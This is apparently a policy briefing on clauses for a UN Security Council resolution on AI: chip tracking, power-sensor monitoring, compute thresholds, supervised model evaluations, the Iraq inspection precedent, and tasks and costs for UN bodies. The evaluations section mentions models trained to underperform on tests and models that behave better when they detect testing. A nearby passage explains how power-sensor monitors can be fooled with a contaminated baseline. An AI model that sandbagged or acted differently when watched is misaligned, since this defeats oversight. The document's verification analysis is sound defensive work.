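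Electricity records can help identify data centres because they draw power steadily, day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. But cryptocurrency mines draw power in a similar pattern, and the United States alone has 137 known ones. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts is too small to pick out among millions of ordinary business customers.

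Neither satellite images nor electricity records show what the computers are doing. A state could put a data centre underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or spread the chips over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. But satellites are available now and need nobody's permission, which is a great advantage for the Council because states may refuse to admit inspectors. Electricity records require the cooperation of the utility, and therefore usually of the state.

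### Counting the chips

Tracking chips from the factory onwards is more promising because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced manufacturing machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

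The owners of chips are easier to trace than the chips' locations. Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it relied on public sources and looked only for large sites.

The industry is starting to build a tracking system for commercial and legal reasons. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software helps customers show American export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

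Nvidia's location tool covers a little over 100,000 chips, about half of one per cent of Epoch's world total. It can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, and Nvidia has given no date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a company can rent chips in another country without importing any, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. Congress may go further. A House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's defence bill contains similar text, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

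An American company that reports to American officials is not a neutral inspector, and it cannot track chips that Huawei makes in China. A system that both the United States and China accepted would have to cover factories in both countries. Smugglers could still divert chips in transit, and tracking new chips would not locate those already sold. However, a chip register is less intrusive than inspecting software.

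### Records on the chip and sensors beside it

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed three measures for monitoring AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of whatever model was in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to show inspectors which training run had produced that snapshot. Supply chain monitoring would stop anyone from amassing untracked chips. Much of the later research develops one of these three ideas.

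On-chip records give the most direct view of what a chip has done, but only if both sides trust the chip, and they have reason not to. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on a certified Intel security component. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

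Sensors outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognise permitted work, in this case running a model or sitting idle, without any examples of cheating. Kimpson then trained a model on the chip, sometimes disguising the training in one of five ways, and the program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second intervals that contained training. When he hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, the program detected them all, typically within three seconds.

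The method can fail without anyone noticing. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what normal work looks like, the program may classify training as normal. In one test, adding 18 contaminated intervals to 340 clean ones was enough to stop it from detecting one type of hidden training. The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

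Another option is to record the data that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a recording device that neither side would have to take on trust, but it is only a design so far. Monitoring might require a sensor or recorder for every chip, in which case both governments would have to check millions of devices for hidden spying functions.

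None of this equipment is ready for use against a state determined to cheat. There is demand for it, however. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. American, Chinese and European researchers have also begun working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing before the US and China could agree on practical arrangements.

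### What the arithmetic can tell an inspector

Chip counts are useful when an inspector can use them to estimate what a site could have trained. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An H100 can in theory perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second, but it is idle much of the time until data arrives, so 400 trillion useful operations a second is a fair assumption.

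10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That takes 694 hours, or 29 days, on 100,000 chips. The B200, from Nvidia's more recent Blackwell generation, has a theoretical speed of about 2,250 trillion operations a second. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, it would do 900 trillion.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 400 trillion | 900 trillion |
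| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | 69 million | 31 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 13 days |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 289 days | 129 days |

A training run of this size would normally take over four months at a site with 10,000 B200 chips. To rule out a run, however, an inspector should assume that the chips work at their full theoretical speed, which cuts the time to 51 days. Many developers now use less precise arithmetic for part of their training, which could halve that time. Inspectors who came only twice a year could therefore miss the whole run.

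The same figures show how accurate the records must be. A site with 100,000 B200s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If its logs and sensors leave 10 per cent of that time unexplained, almost three runs of 10^26 operations could fit in the gap. To exclude even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors to be imprecise, so inspectors may not yet be able to meet this standard.

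Smaller runs are harder to check. A draft agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. That is a thousandth of the run in the table, so 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container, could do it in the same 29 days. Adapting a model to recognise tanks might take even less compute. Compute accounting can therefore help to check a limit on frontier models, but it is nearly useless for most military AI.

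Any threshold also becomes outdated as chips improve and multiply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rivals. As compute grows, a country that cheats can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. That figure depends heavily on Gan's assumptions, but it is a good reason to review a compute threshold every year.

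### Supervised model evaluations

In a supervised evaluation, inspectors watch a developer test a model, or run agreed tests on it themselves. This is the only method here that shows whether a model can do things such as break into a network. It could also give other governments some confidence in the national tests called for in paragraph 12.

A dishonest developer could submit a weaker model for testing, or train the real one to do badly on the test. A capable model that detects the test might also behave better than usual. To catch a substituted model, inspectors can take a digital fingerprint of the model they tested and compare it, at random times, with the one the company is running. They have no fully reliable way to tell whether a model is performing below its ability. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because testers only find the dangers they think to look for.

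Confidential computing lets a developer and inspectors run a supervised evaluation in an agreed program without the developer revealing the model or the inspectors revealing their questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group, so supervised evaluation is close to ready for companies that cooperate. Using it on models that an army has adapted for its own use would face all the objections to inspecting military software.

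### Interviews and whistleblowers

People are often a better source of information about violations than machines. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A government that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would have to keep a similar number of people quiet, along with the builders and electricians at the data centre. Any of them could report any kind of violation, including tampering with the sensors.

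Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. They would limit the questions to an agreed list, to protect trade secrets. States could set this up quickly because it needs no new technology.

It is uncertain how well interviewing staff would work. A state could restrict the forbidden work to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and AI may reduce the number of people needed. In many countries, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a military programme would be committing treason. Paragraph 14 protects employees who report incidents to their own government, but this does not help if that government is the one breaking the rules. Interviews would be especially important for checking limits on research itself, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre. *Verifying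 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines such limits.

### What inspectors needed in Iraq

The Council has ordered intrusive inspections before. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, resolution 687 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where.

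Iraq's declarations were false, and it resisted giving inspectors access from the start. In August 1991 the Security Council demanded, in Resolution 707, unconditional access to any site, record or person. A month later, Iraqi forces held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear programme. The inspectors also had their own aircraft, cameras at monitored sites, and intelligence from other governments.

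With these powers, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. Partly by counting imports, it also exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not explain where it had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Chip accounting relies on the same reasoning as the import records, and whistleblower programmes are meant to encourage insiders like Kamel to come forward.

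UNSCOM's history shows the risk that a state will use inspections to spy. Iraq refused or delayed access to presidential palaces and other sites, the inspectors left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain began bombing within hours. Early the next year, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports confirmed Iraq's allegations, and opponents of any future inspectorate would cite them.

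The Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. Iraq did not let them in until November 2002, when resolution 1441 offered it a "final opportunity" to comply and American troops were gathering in the region. In under four months the inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no evidence of revived chemical or biological programmes. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that the remaining questions would take months to resolve. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

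UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body, could not prove that Iraq's banned weapons were gone, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping proper records. Inspectors would have the same difficulty verifying a government's claim that it had deleted a dangerous AI model, and they would have no wreckage to examine.

Iraq accepted all this because it had lost a war, was under sanctions and later faced an invasion. No permanent member would accept similar terms, and few other governments would. A resolution could begin with something far more modest:

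> 16. *Invites* States in which developers of frontier models operate to agree in pairs, by 31 December 2027, on a trial in which each declares one civilian data centre, lets the other's inspectors look for 300 of its declared chips at random, and informs the Secretary-General what the trial established and whether it exposed any confidential information;

The trial would show whether inspectors from a rival country can count chips without learning too much, which nobody knows yet. Because each state would choose its own site, the trial would not show whether a state had other sites. If the trial worked, a second one could add power sensors.

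### Ranking the measures

The table starts with the measures that outsiders could check most easily. The order is a matter of judgement, and the fourth row in particular could move up if the sensors improve.

| Measure | What outsiders could establish | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a contact point | Whether somebody answers a test call | Whether that person can get information in a crisis |
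| 2. Publishing reports, policies and laws | Whether the text exists and what it says | Whether officials follow it |
| 3. Declaring large data centres and chips | Large omissions, from satellites, sales records and spot checks | Small or well-concealed sites |
| 4. Limiting the size of training runs | Whether declared sites had enough chips and time for a larger run | Runs on undeclared chips, or within the margin of error |
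| 5. Testing models before release | Whether a repeat of the tests gives the same results | Models that nobody releases, and dangers nobody tests for |
| 6. Notifying other states of AI incidents | Missing notices, if the victim discovers the intrusion | Intrusions the victim never notices or cannot trace |
| 7. Protecting model weights | Weak defences, if an independent body tests them | Successful thefts |
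| 8. Human judgement and limits on autonomous weapons | A little, from wreckage, leaks or records that a state chooses to share | How the software was set during an attack |
| 9. Human control over nuclear launch | Almost nothing beyond the published policy | The command system itself |

The measures at the top of the table mostly call for paperwork. A drafter can sometimes move a measure up the table by adding a step that leaves evidence. Paragraph 8 does this for nuclear weapons by calling for a published rule, which officers can cite against an order that breaks it. The resolution should still not claim that publication "ensures" or "verifies" human control.

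### What an uncheckable promise is worth

States have made useful promises that nobody could check. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. Without a treaty or inspections, the two sides took thousands of warheads out of service, although US officials later doubted that Russia had made all the cuts it had promised.

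The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to check that states complied. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and joined it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Verification matters less when a commitment makes a state safer even if its rival cheats. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons that terrorists or rebellious officers might seize, and each was safer for doing so whatever the other did. Similarly, a country that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches avoids an accidental war started by its own software, even if its rival has lied about doing the same. Limits on autonomous weapons are riskier to promise without verification, because an army that observed the limits could lose battles to one that did not.

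A promise that inspectors cannot verify can also become easier to check later, since defectors, leaked documents or captured weapons may provide the missing evidence. Other governments can then point to a commitment the state has broken. If the state had made no such promise, a leaked order letting drones attack without human approval would show only that its army had a policy others disliked.

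## Tasks for the Secretary-General and the Council's own bodies

A resolution can also give work to the UN's own staff and committees. These tasks require nothing new from armed forces and almost nothing from AI companies. They are also easy to check, because the Council can see whether the Secretary-General delivered a report by the deadline, though it is harder to make sure that anyone uses the report.

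### Ten options and five gaps

In its March 2026 study, Security Council Report offers ten options for dealing with new technologies. Council members could set up an informal expert group, pledge to raise technology in their regular work, use closed meetings more often, and hold formal meetings on particular cyber incidents. Other governments could ask the Secretary-General how the Council and the General Assembly should divide the work on cyber security, revive a dormant group of interested states, and run workshops. The UN Secretariat could ask to brief the Council after an incident, and could collect the Council's agreed wording on technology in one reference document. Companies, researchers and campaigners could form a working group to advise Council members.

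Security Council Report expects formal texts to be hard to agree on, so none of the ten needs a resolution. A resolution would mostly add dates, money and some continuity when the members who care about the subject leave the Council.

"Aware but Unwired", from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists five things the Council cannot yet do well. The table matches them with the options.

| Gap identified by NYU | Options that would help | What would still be missing |
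|---|---|---|
| No structured access to technical expertise | Expert group, outside working group, reference document | Funding, and any duty to listen |
| AI seldom considered in work on particular countries | Expert group, pledges, workshops | A written record of what AI changed in each conflict |
| Difficulty in attributing responsibility | Meetings on specific incidents | Somebody to investigate |
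| Unclear when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 | None | A finding by the Council |
| Slow use of AI in the Council's own work | Expert group, as a topic for discussion | Tools, training and money |

The two lists agree on expertise, on country work and on adapting what exists instead of creating a new formal body. They are not fully independent, since the NYU paper came out at least five months later and was probably written with the earlier study in mind. They differ on attribution. Security Council Report wants incident meetings that do not prejudge responsibility. Such meetings would be easier to hold but would not help the victim identify its attacker.

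### A report with a deadline

The Council's experience with small arms shows that requesting a report may not lead to action. In August 2001 it asked the Secretary-General how it could address these weapons in the conflicts on its agenda. He sent recommendations in September 2002. In 2005 he reported that the Council and the Assembly still had "no structured interaction" on the subject and proposed a small committee, which was never set up. The Council held no debate on the Secretary-General's 2011 report.

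Resolution 2788 of July 2025, on settling disputes peacefully, did better. According to Global Issues, it asked for recommendations on strengthening the UN's mechanisms. The Council debated them on 23 July 2026. In Latvia's speech that day, *Statement of Disputes*, Pavluta-Deslandes (2026) credits Pakistan with championing the resolution. Pakistan was still a Council member a year after the resolution and could press for the debate. An AI resolution needs a sponsor that will also still be on the Council a year later, such as Latvia, whose term runs to the end of 2027.

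A drafter should expect resistance. In October 2024 the Council adopted its first presidential statement on science and security. Security Council Report says that early drafts encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular situations, and that members took this out. But a resolution could keep such wording despite an elected member's objection. A clause might read:

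> 17. *Requests* the Secretary-General to report by 30 September 2027 on each situation on the Council's agenda in which there is evidence that AI has affected the conduct of hostilities, the safety of civilians or compliance with sanctions, with recommendations addressed to the Council, and *decides* to discuss the report within 60 days;

The words "each situation" are meant to rule out a general essay on opportunities and risks. The deadline gives a new Secretary-General, who takes office on 1 January, nine months to prepare.

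A cheaper option would be to add AI to existing reports. The Secretary-General reports twice a year on the threat from Islamic State, and the UN's presentation of the February 2026 report to the Council already covered AI. Diplomats who work on a conflict are more likely to read two paragraphs on AI in their usual report than a separate document on technology.

### Briefings and the informal expert group

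In the September 2025 debate, Slovenia proposed regular briefings on how AI affects the Council's agenda, which the Stimson Center called a practical way forward. Any Council president can already schedule such a briefing. A resolution would keep the briefings going under presidents with other interests, but with a fixed schedule there may sometimes be little to report.

The briefing would be more useful if it were tied to an event. Members can raise urgent matters in closed consultations under "any other business", generally without everyone's consent. Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States did so in March 2020 over a cyberattack on Georgia. UN officials can also brief members this way, as they did in October 2023 on the difficulties of withdrawing peacekeepers from Mali.

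> 18. *Requests* the Secretary-General to offer the Council a closed briefing within seven days of learning that an AI incident has disrupted an essential service in another State or the work of a UN mission;

Closed consultations leave no public record. Governments may speak more frankly, but outsiders could check only that the briefing took place.

The informal expert group already exists. Greece and Latvia announced it with eight other Council members, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News, and it first met in November, less than eight months after Security Council Report recommended one. Its model is a group on the protection of civilians that has met since 2009. That group does not negotiate. UN humanitarian officials brief it, usually before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, and members use what they learn in the Council's negotiations.

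Participation in the technology group is voluntary, so no member can block it, but it cannot speak for the Council. It also depends on a few enthusiastic governments, and one of them, Greece, is about to leave the Council. A resolution could ask UNODA to prepare the group's meetings so that the group continues after its founders leave. The resolution should not define the group's task, because that would give sceptical members a chance to narrow it.

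### A committee, a panel or a list of experts

A formal committee would be much harder to obtain. The NYU center says that a dedicated body would need more consensus among the permanent members than now exists. The Council could arguably avoid a veto by treating the decision as procedural, because the Charter places its power to create subsidiary bodies under the heading "Procedure". It used that argument in 1959 to send a subcommittee to Laos, although the Soviet Union voted against. The Soviet Union called the decision illegal, and an AI committee created in the same way would get little cooperation from the outvoted member.

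A committee would also have little to do yet. The counter-terrorism committee and the 1540 Committee monitor binding orders, whereas most of the paragraphs suggested so far only call upon states to act. All fifteen Council members would sit on an AI committee and would normally decide by consensus, so any of them could hold up its work.

A standing list of experts would address the attribution gap more cheaply. The Secretary-General already has one for investigating alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons, which the Council endorsed in resolution 620 of 1988. Governments nominate specialists and laboratories, and the Secretary-General calls on them only when needed. In 2013 a team appointed by the Secretary-General confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used near Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

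> 19. *Requests* the Secretary-General to establish, by 31 December 2027, a list of experts nominated by Member States who can help an affected State, at its request, to determine whether an AI system caused an incident;

These experts would probably face a similar limit, because the developer's records may be in a country that refuses to share them. But in the power-cut example, simply learning that the intruder was an AI agent would have given the victim a reason to ask whether the intrusion was an accident before planning its retaliation.

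### AI expertise in sanctions panels

The Council has received some of its most specific information on AI from its sanctions panels, small teams of independent experts who investigate violations. The team that monitors sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida reported that the Somali group Al-Shabaab had used AI to translate its messages, and that Islamic State had experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks. Islamic State also circulated advice on using ChatGPT without detection. In 2021 the panel on Libya described weapons that had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The panel did not establish how far people had controlled each attack, the most important fact for the debate on autonomous weapons.

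None of these findings has led to sanctions aimed at AI. The nearest precedent is a failed attempt to act against North Korean hacking. Year after year, the panel on North Korea documented thefts by hackers, in some periods totaling more than a billion dollars. In May 2022 the United States proposed a resolution that would have called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for such attacks. Security Council Report says this language had strong support in the negotiations, but China and Russia vetoed the resolution, which contained many other measures.

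A more modest clause could say how existing sanctions apply to AI. In 2015 the Council confirmed that the freeze on terrorists' assets covers resources used for "Internet hosting and related services". It could extend the same reasoning:

> 20. *Confirms* that the asset freeze on ISIL (Da'esh), Al-Qaida and associated individuals and groups applies to resources used to provide them with AI models or compute, and *requests* the Secretary-General to appoint, by 30 June 2027, an expert in AI and digital forensics to assist all sanctions panels;

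The first half would be binding because the asset freeze already is. AI companies would have to refuse customers on the sanctions list, as they should now. This would have little practical effect, since a propagandist can use a free chatbot under a false name or download an open model. The expert shared by the sanctions panels would probably achieve more. Most panels have only a handful of members, chosen for their knowledge of arms, finance or a region, and few could examine the software of a captured drone.

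### AI in the mandates of peace operations

Drones entered peacekeeping quickly once a mission needed them. In December 2012, during a rebellion in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Secretary-General proposed surveillance drones for the UN mission there. The Council took note of the proposal in January 2013, on the understanding that the mission would use them case by case. In March, in resolution 2098, the Council directed the mission to watch the border for arms shipments, including with drones. The mandate named drones as one means of carrying out a task, which is a good pattern for AI.

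Some missions have started without a mandate. The one in Cyprus is building an AI agent to search its own historical records, and the one in the Central African Republic is developing another to combine its analysis. A UN tool called Unite Wave listens to local radio in dozens of languages for hate speech and false stories. A clause for all missions might read:

> 21. *Requests* the Secretary-General, in consultation with host States, to use AI tools where they can help peace operations to warn of attacks on civilians or UN personnel, to ensure that a member of staff checks each warning before the mission acts on it, and to state in each mission's regular report how many warnings were correct, false or missing;

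The count would show whether the tools work, but it could also embarrass a mission that had ignored a correct warning. The reference to host states answers a concern that China raised in 2021, when it asked missions to consult governments before using surveillance technology on their territory. Yet in some conflicts the host government is a danger to civilians, and consulting it could reveal what the mission can see. The Stimson Center warns that an intruder in a mission's systems could also use the data to learn where vulnerable people are sheltering.

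The NYU center suggests starting with AI for prevention and peacekeeping because it may be less contested than rules for military AI. The record only partly supports this. One member insisted on deleting a reference to peace operations and early warning from the 2024 presidential statement, and Russia argued that the Council should not encroach on the Assembly's peacekeeping committee. Since then the idea has gained support. In April 2025 Greece urged the Council to explore it, according to the Greek Foreign Ministry's *UN Security Council Arria Formula Meeting on ‘Harnessing safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI’* (2025). The informal dialogue of September 2026 was about practical uses of this kind, and in November India backed AI tools for early warning and mediation, ETV Bharat reported. NYU is probably right that starting with peacekeeping would be easier, though still difficult.

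The 2025 mandate for South Sudan replaced the 2024 mandate's "misinformation and disinformation" with "false and falsified information", and a drafter should use the newer phrase.

### Using the Assembly's bodies without copying them

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its preliminary report in July 2026 warned of AI's potential use "as a destructive tool" and of difficulties in controlling it, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. The Council could use this work without commissioning any of its own:

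> 22. *Invites* the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to brief the Council within 60 days of publishing each annual report, on those findings that bear on international peace and security;

The resolution would use the verb "invites" because the panel belongs to the General Assembly and the Council should not give it orders. Yoshua Bengio's appearance before the Council in September is a precedent. The panel covers only non-military AI, so the Council would have to rely on UNODA and UNIDIR for military AI.

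The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the same limit, but it includes every government. It would be a suitable place to agree on a common definition of AI incidents, which the Council's fifteen members should not write for the other 178 UN member states. The Council could use its own working definition in paragraph 4 until governments agree on a better one in the Dialogue.

The Global Mechanism on ICT security is the Assembly's new permanent forum on cyber threats, replacing a series of temporary groups. It covers norms, international law, confidence-building and help for poorer states. Progress has been slow. Its organisational meeting ended without an agreed agenda for the first full session, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports. Many delegations want it to apply the existing norms instead of writing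 new ones, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

The Council can support the General Assembly's norms and tools by pointing to them when an incident occurs. In September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, Russia told the Council that the UN directory of cyber contact points existed for such situations and urged the parties to use it. A paragraph in the resolution recommending the directory for AI incidents would repeat advice Russia has already given the Council, which should make it harder for Russia to object that the Council is duplicating the Assembly's work.

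### Review dates and expiry dates

AI changes fast enough that any resolution on it will need revision. The resolution could set a review date, which obliges the Council to look at it again but leaves it in force, or an expiry date, which ends it unless the Council votes to renew it.

The sanctions on North Korea, for example, have no end date, but the mandate of the expert panel that monitored them needed annual renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions still apply, but the UN no longer has a team of experts to report on them. Eleven governments have since set up their own monitoring group outside the UN, but it has less claim to be impartial.

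> 23. *Decides* to review paragraphs 17 to 22 by 31 December 2029, and that they shall continue to apply unless the Council decides otherwise;

Under this wording, members could end the tasks only through a new resolution, so an outdated paragraph could also stay in force. Some governments may accept the tasks only if they expire. If so, the drafter should ask for them to expire after five years rather than one.

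### What the tasks would cost

The figures below are rough guesses. They assume $200,000 a year for each expert or experienced official, and leave out travel, translation and software.

| Task | Who would do it | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report under paragraph 17 | One UNODA official for six months | $100,000 |
| Closed briefings | Existing UN staff | Almost nothing |
| Support for the expert group | Half of one UNODA post | $100,000 a year |
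| List of experts | One official to maintain it | $200,000 a year, plus each investigation |
| Shared expert for sanctions panels | One specialist | $200,000 a year |
| AI tools in peace operations | One analyst in each of five missions | $1 million a year |
| New committee | Five experts and three support staff | $1.6 million a year |
| Review in 2029 | Council diplomats | Almost nothing |

These sums are small compared with the cost of a single peacekeeping mission, but the UN is short of money. The General Assembly approves the UN's budget, so governments outside the Council would have a say in whether the work happens.

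### Whether this only produces more meetings

A sceptic could point out that the Council's meetings on AI have not led to a resolution, and that another briefing will not change the permanent members' interests. The NYU center partly agrees, saying that the Council mostly has the machinery but lacks the political will. Earlier initiatives have also become routine. Members who pledged in 2021 to give more attention to women's role in peace and security have lately held joint press appearances more consistently than they have changed the Council's everyday work.

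One reply is that expertise can make agreement easier. The Global's *Science at the UNSC Report 2* (2024), which draws on documents and interviews, found that technical advice can narrow a topic until members see where they already agree. This is plausible for a question such as which drone parts to embargo, but much less so for whether the Council should deal with AI at all, because both sides of that dispute already understand the subject well enough.

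The better reply is that some of these tasks feed into decisions the Council has to make anyway. It renews peacekeeping mandates and updates sanctions lists on a fixed timetable, and in the Congo it added a proposal from the Secretary-General to a mandate within three months. The sceptic is largely right about annual debates and general reports, but the objection is much weaker for a briefing on AI-guided drones a month before the Council renews the mandate of a mission those drones are attacking.

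## How governments judge a proposed measure

A delegation in New York rarely decides alone whether to support a paragraph. It sends the draft home, where the foreign ministry shows it to defence, intelligence, justice, finance and trade officials, who each look for different problems. A drafter who anticipates these problems can fix many paragraphs before anyone objects.

### What a foreign ministry asks about a clause

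Most of the comments that come back from a capital concern one of seven questions:

- Does it limit our forces or companies more than our rivals'? Paragraph 12, on testing frontier models, has the same wording for every state but would mainly affect the United States and China. The burden differs even between those two, because a 30-day wait before release costs more to a company with the newest model than to one that is catching up.
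- Can we tell if others cheat? A government whose own press and courts would probably expose a breach worries most about rivals that have no free press or independent courts.
- Does it expose secrets? Officials also think about what an enemy could work out by comparing answers over time. If a state's second report says that its legal reviews now cover software updates, a rival may infer that its weapons have started to receive them often.
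- Can our law and budget carry it? Paragraph 14 needs a legal power to make companies report within 24 hours. Some governments can create one by decree, while others need a parliament that may refuse.
- Does it set a precedent for Council authority? A government may have no quarrel with a paragraph on AI and still fear the next one. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body", according to Security Council Report.
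- Does it restrict our access to technology? Pakistan told the Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports.
- Does it belong in the General Assembly instead? Some governments ask this because they have a vote there and no seat on the Council. For others it is a polite way to refuse.

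Access to AI matters for defense as well as development. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used an open Chinese model instead, Delangue told the Council. A country that depends on imported AI could reasonably ask whether a safety rule would leave it blocked in the same way, with no open model to use instead.

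A government may reject a measure outright if it would expose secrets or restrict the armed forces. A lack of laws or money to carry out the measure is easier to deal with, because a later deadline or an offer of help may be enough.

### Objecting to the measure or to the forum

On 2 November 2026, India and Israel were the only states to vote against a General Assembly committee text on regional arms control, which Pakistan and Belarus had sponsored and 180 states supported. PTI's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) reports that India's diplomat objected that arms control is a global issue, and that the UN body the text asked to consider new principles had already agreed guidance on the subject three times. India also voted separately against a paragraph that mentioned proposals for South Asia.

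None of this is opposition to arms control. The sponsors could have deleted the paragraph on South Asia, but India would probably have refused to treat its security as a regional matter, whatever the wording.

When a government votes or speaks against a measure on AI, the drafter can check whether it accepts the measure elsewhere, such as in its own law, in an agreement with one other country or in another international body. If it does, the drafter can try changing who receives a notice or which body is in charge. Better wording is unlikely to help if the government rejects the measure everywhere.

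According to Security Council Report, Brazil warned in 2023 against "over-securitising" AI by concentrating the discussion in the Council, but wanted the Council to stay ready to respond to incidents. Brazil could therefore accept paragraph 18, on briefings after an incident, but object to paragraph 12.

### How the permanent members have voted

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Votes are better evidence of a government's position than speeches, because a government has to choose when it votes.

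The table lists the votes for, votes against and abstentions on six texts. The first vote, on the Assembly's original military AI resolution, and the last both took place in committee.

| Text | Result | United States | China | Russia | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For | Against | For | For |
| Military AI (80/58), December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against | For | For |
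| AI in nuclear command (80/23), December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against | For | For |
| Members of the Scientific Panel, 2026 | 117–2–2 | Against | For | For | For | For |
| Russian draft on civilian AI, November 2026 | 79–57–42 | Probably against | For | For | Probably against | Probably against |

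The military vote results come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both list only the states that opposed a text or abstained, so most of the "for" entries in the first four rows assume that the state took part in the vote. AP reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted for the panel, but it did not name France or Britain.

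#### The American change of mind

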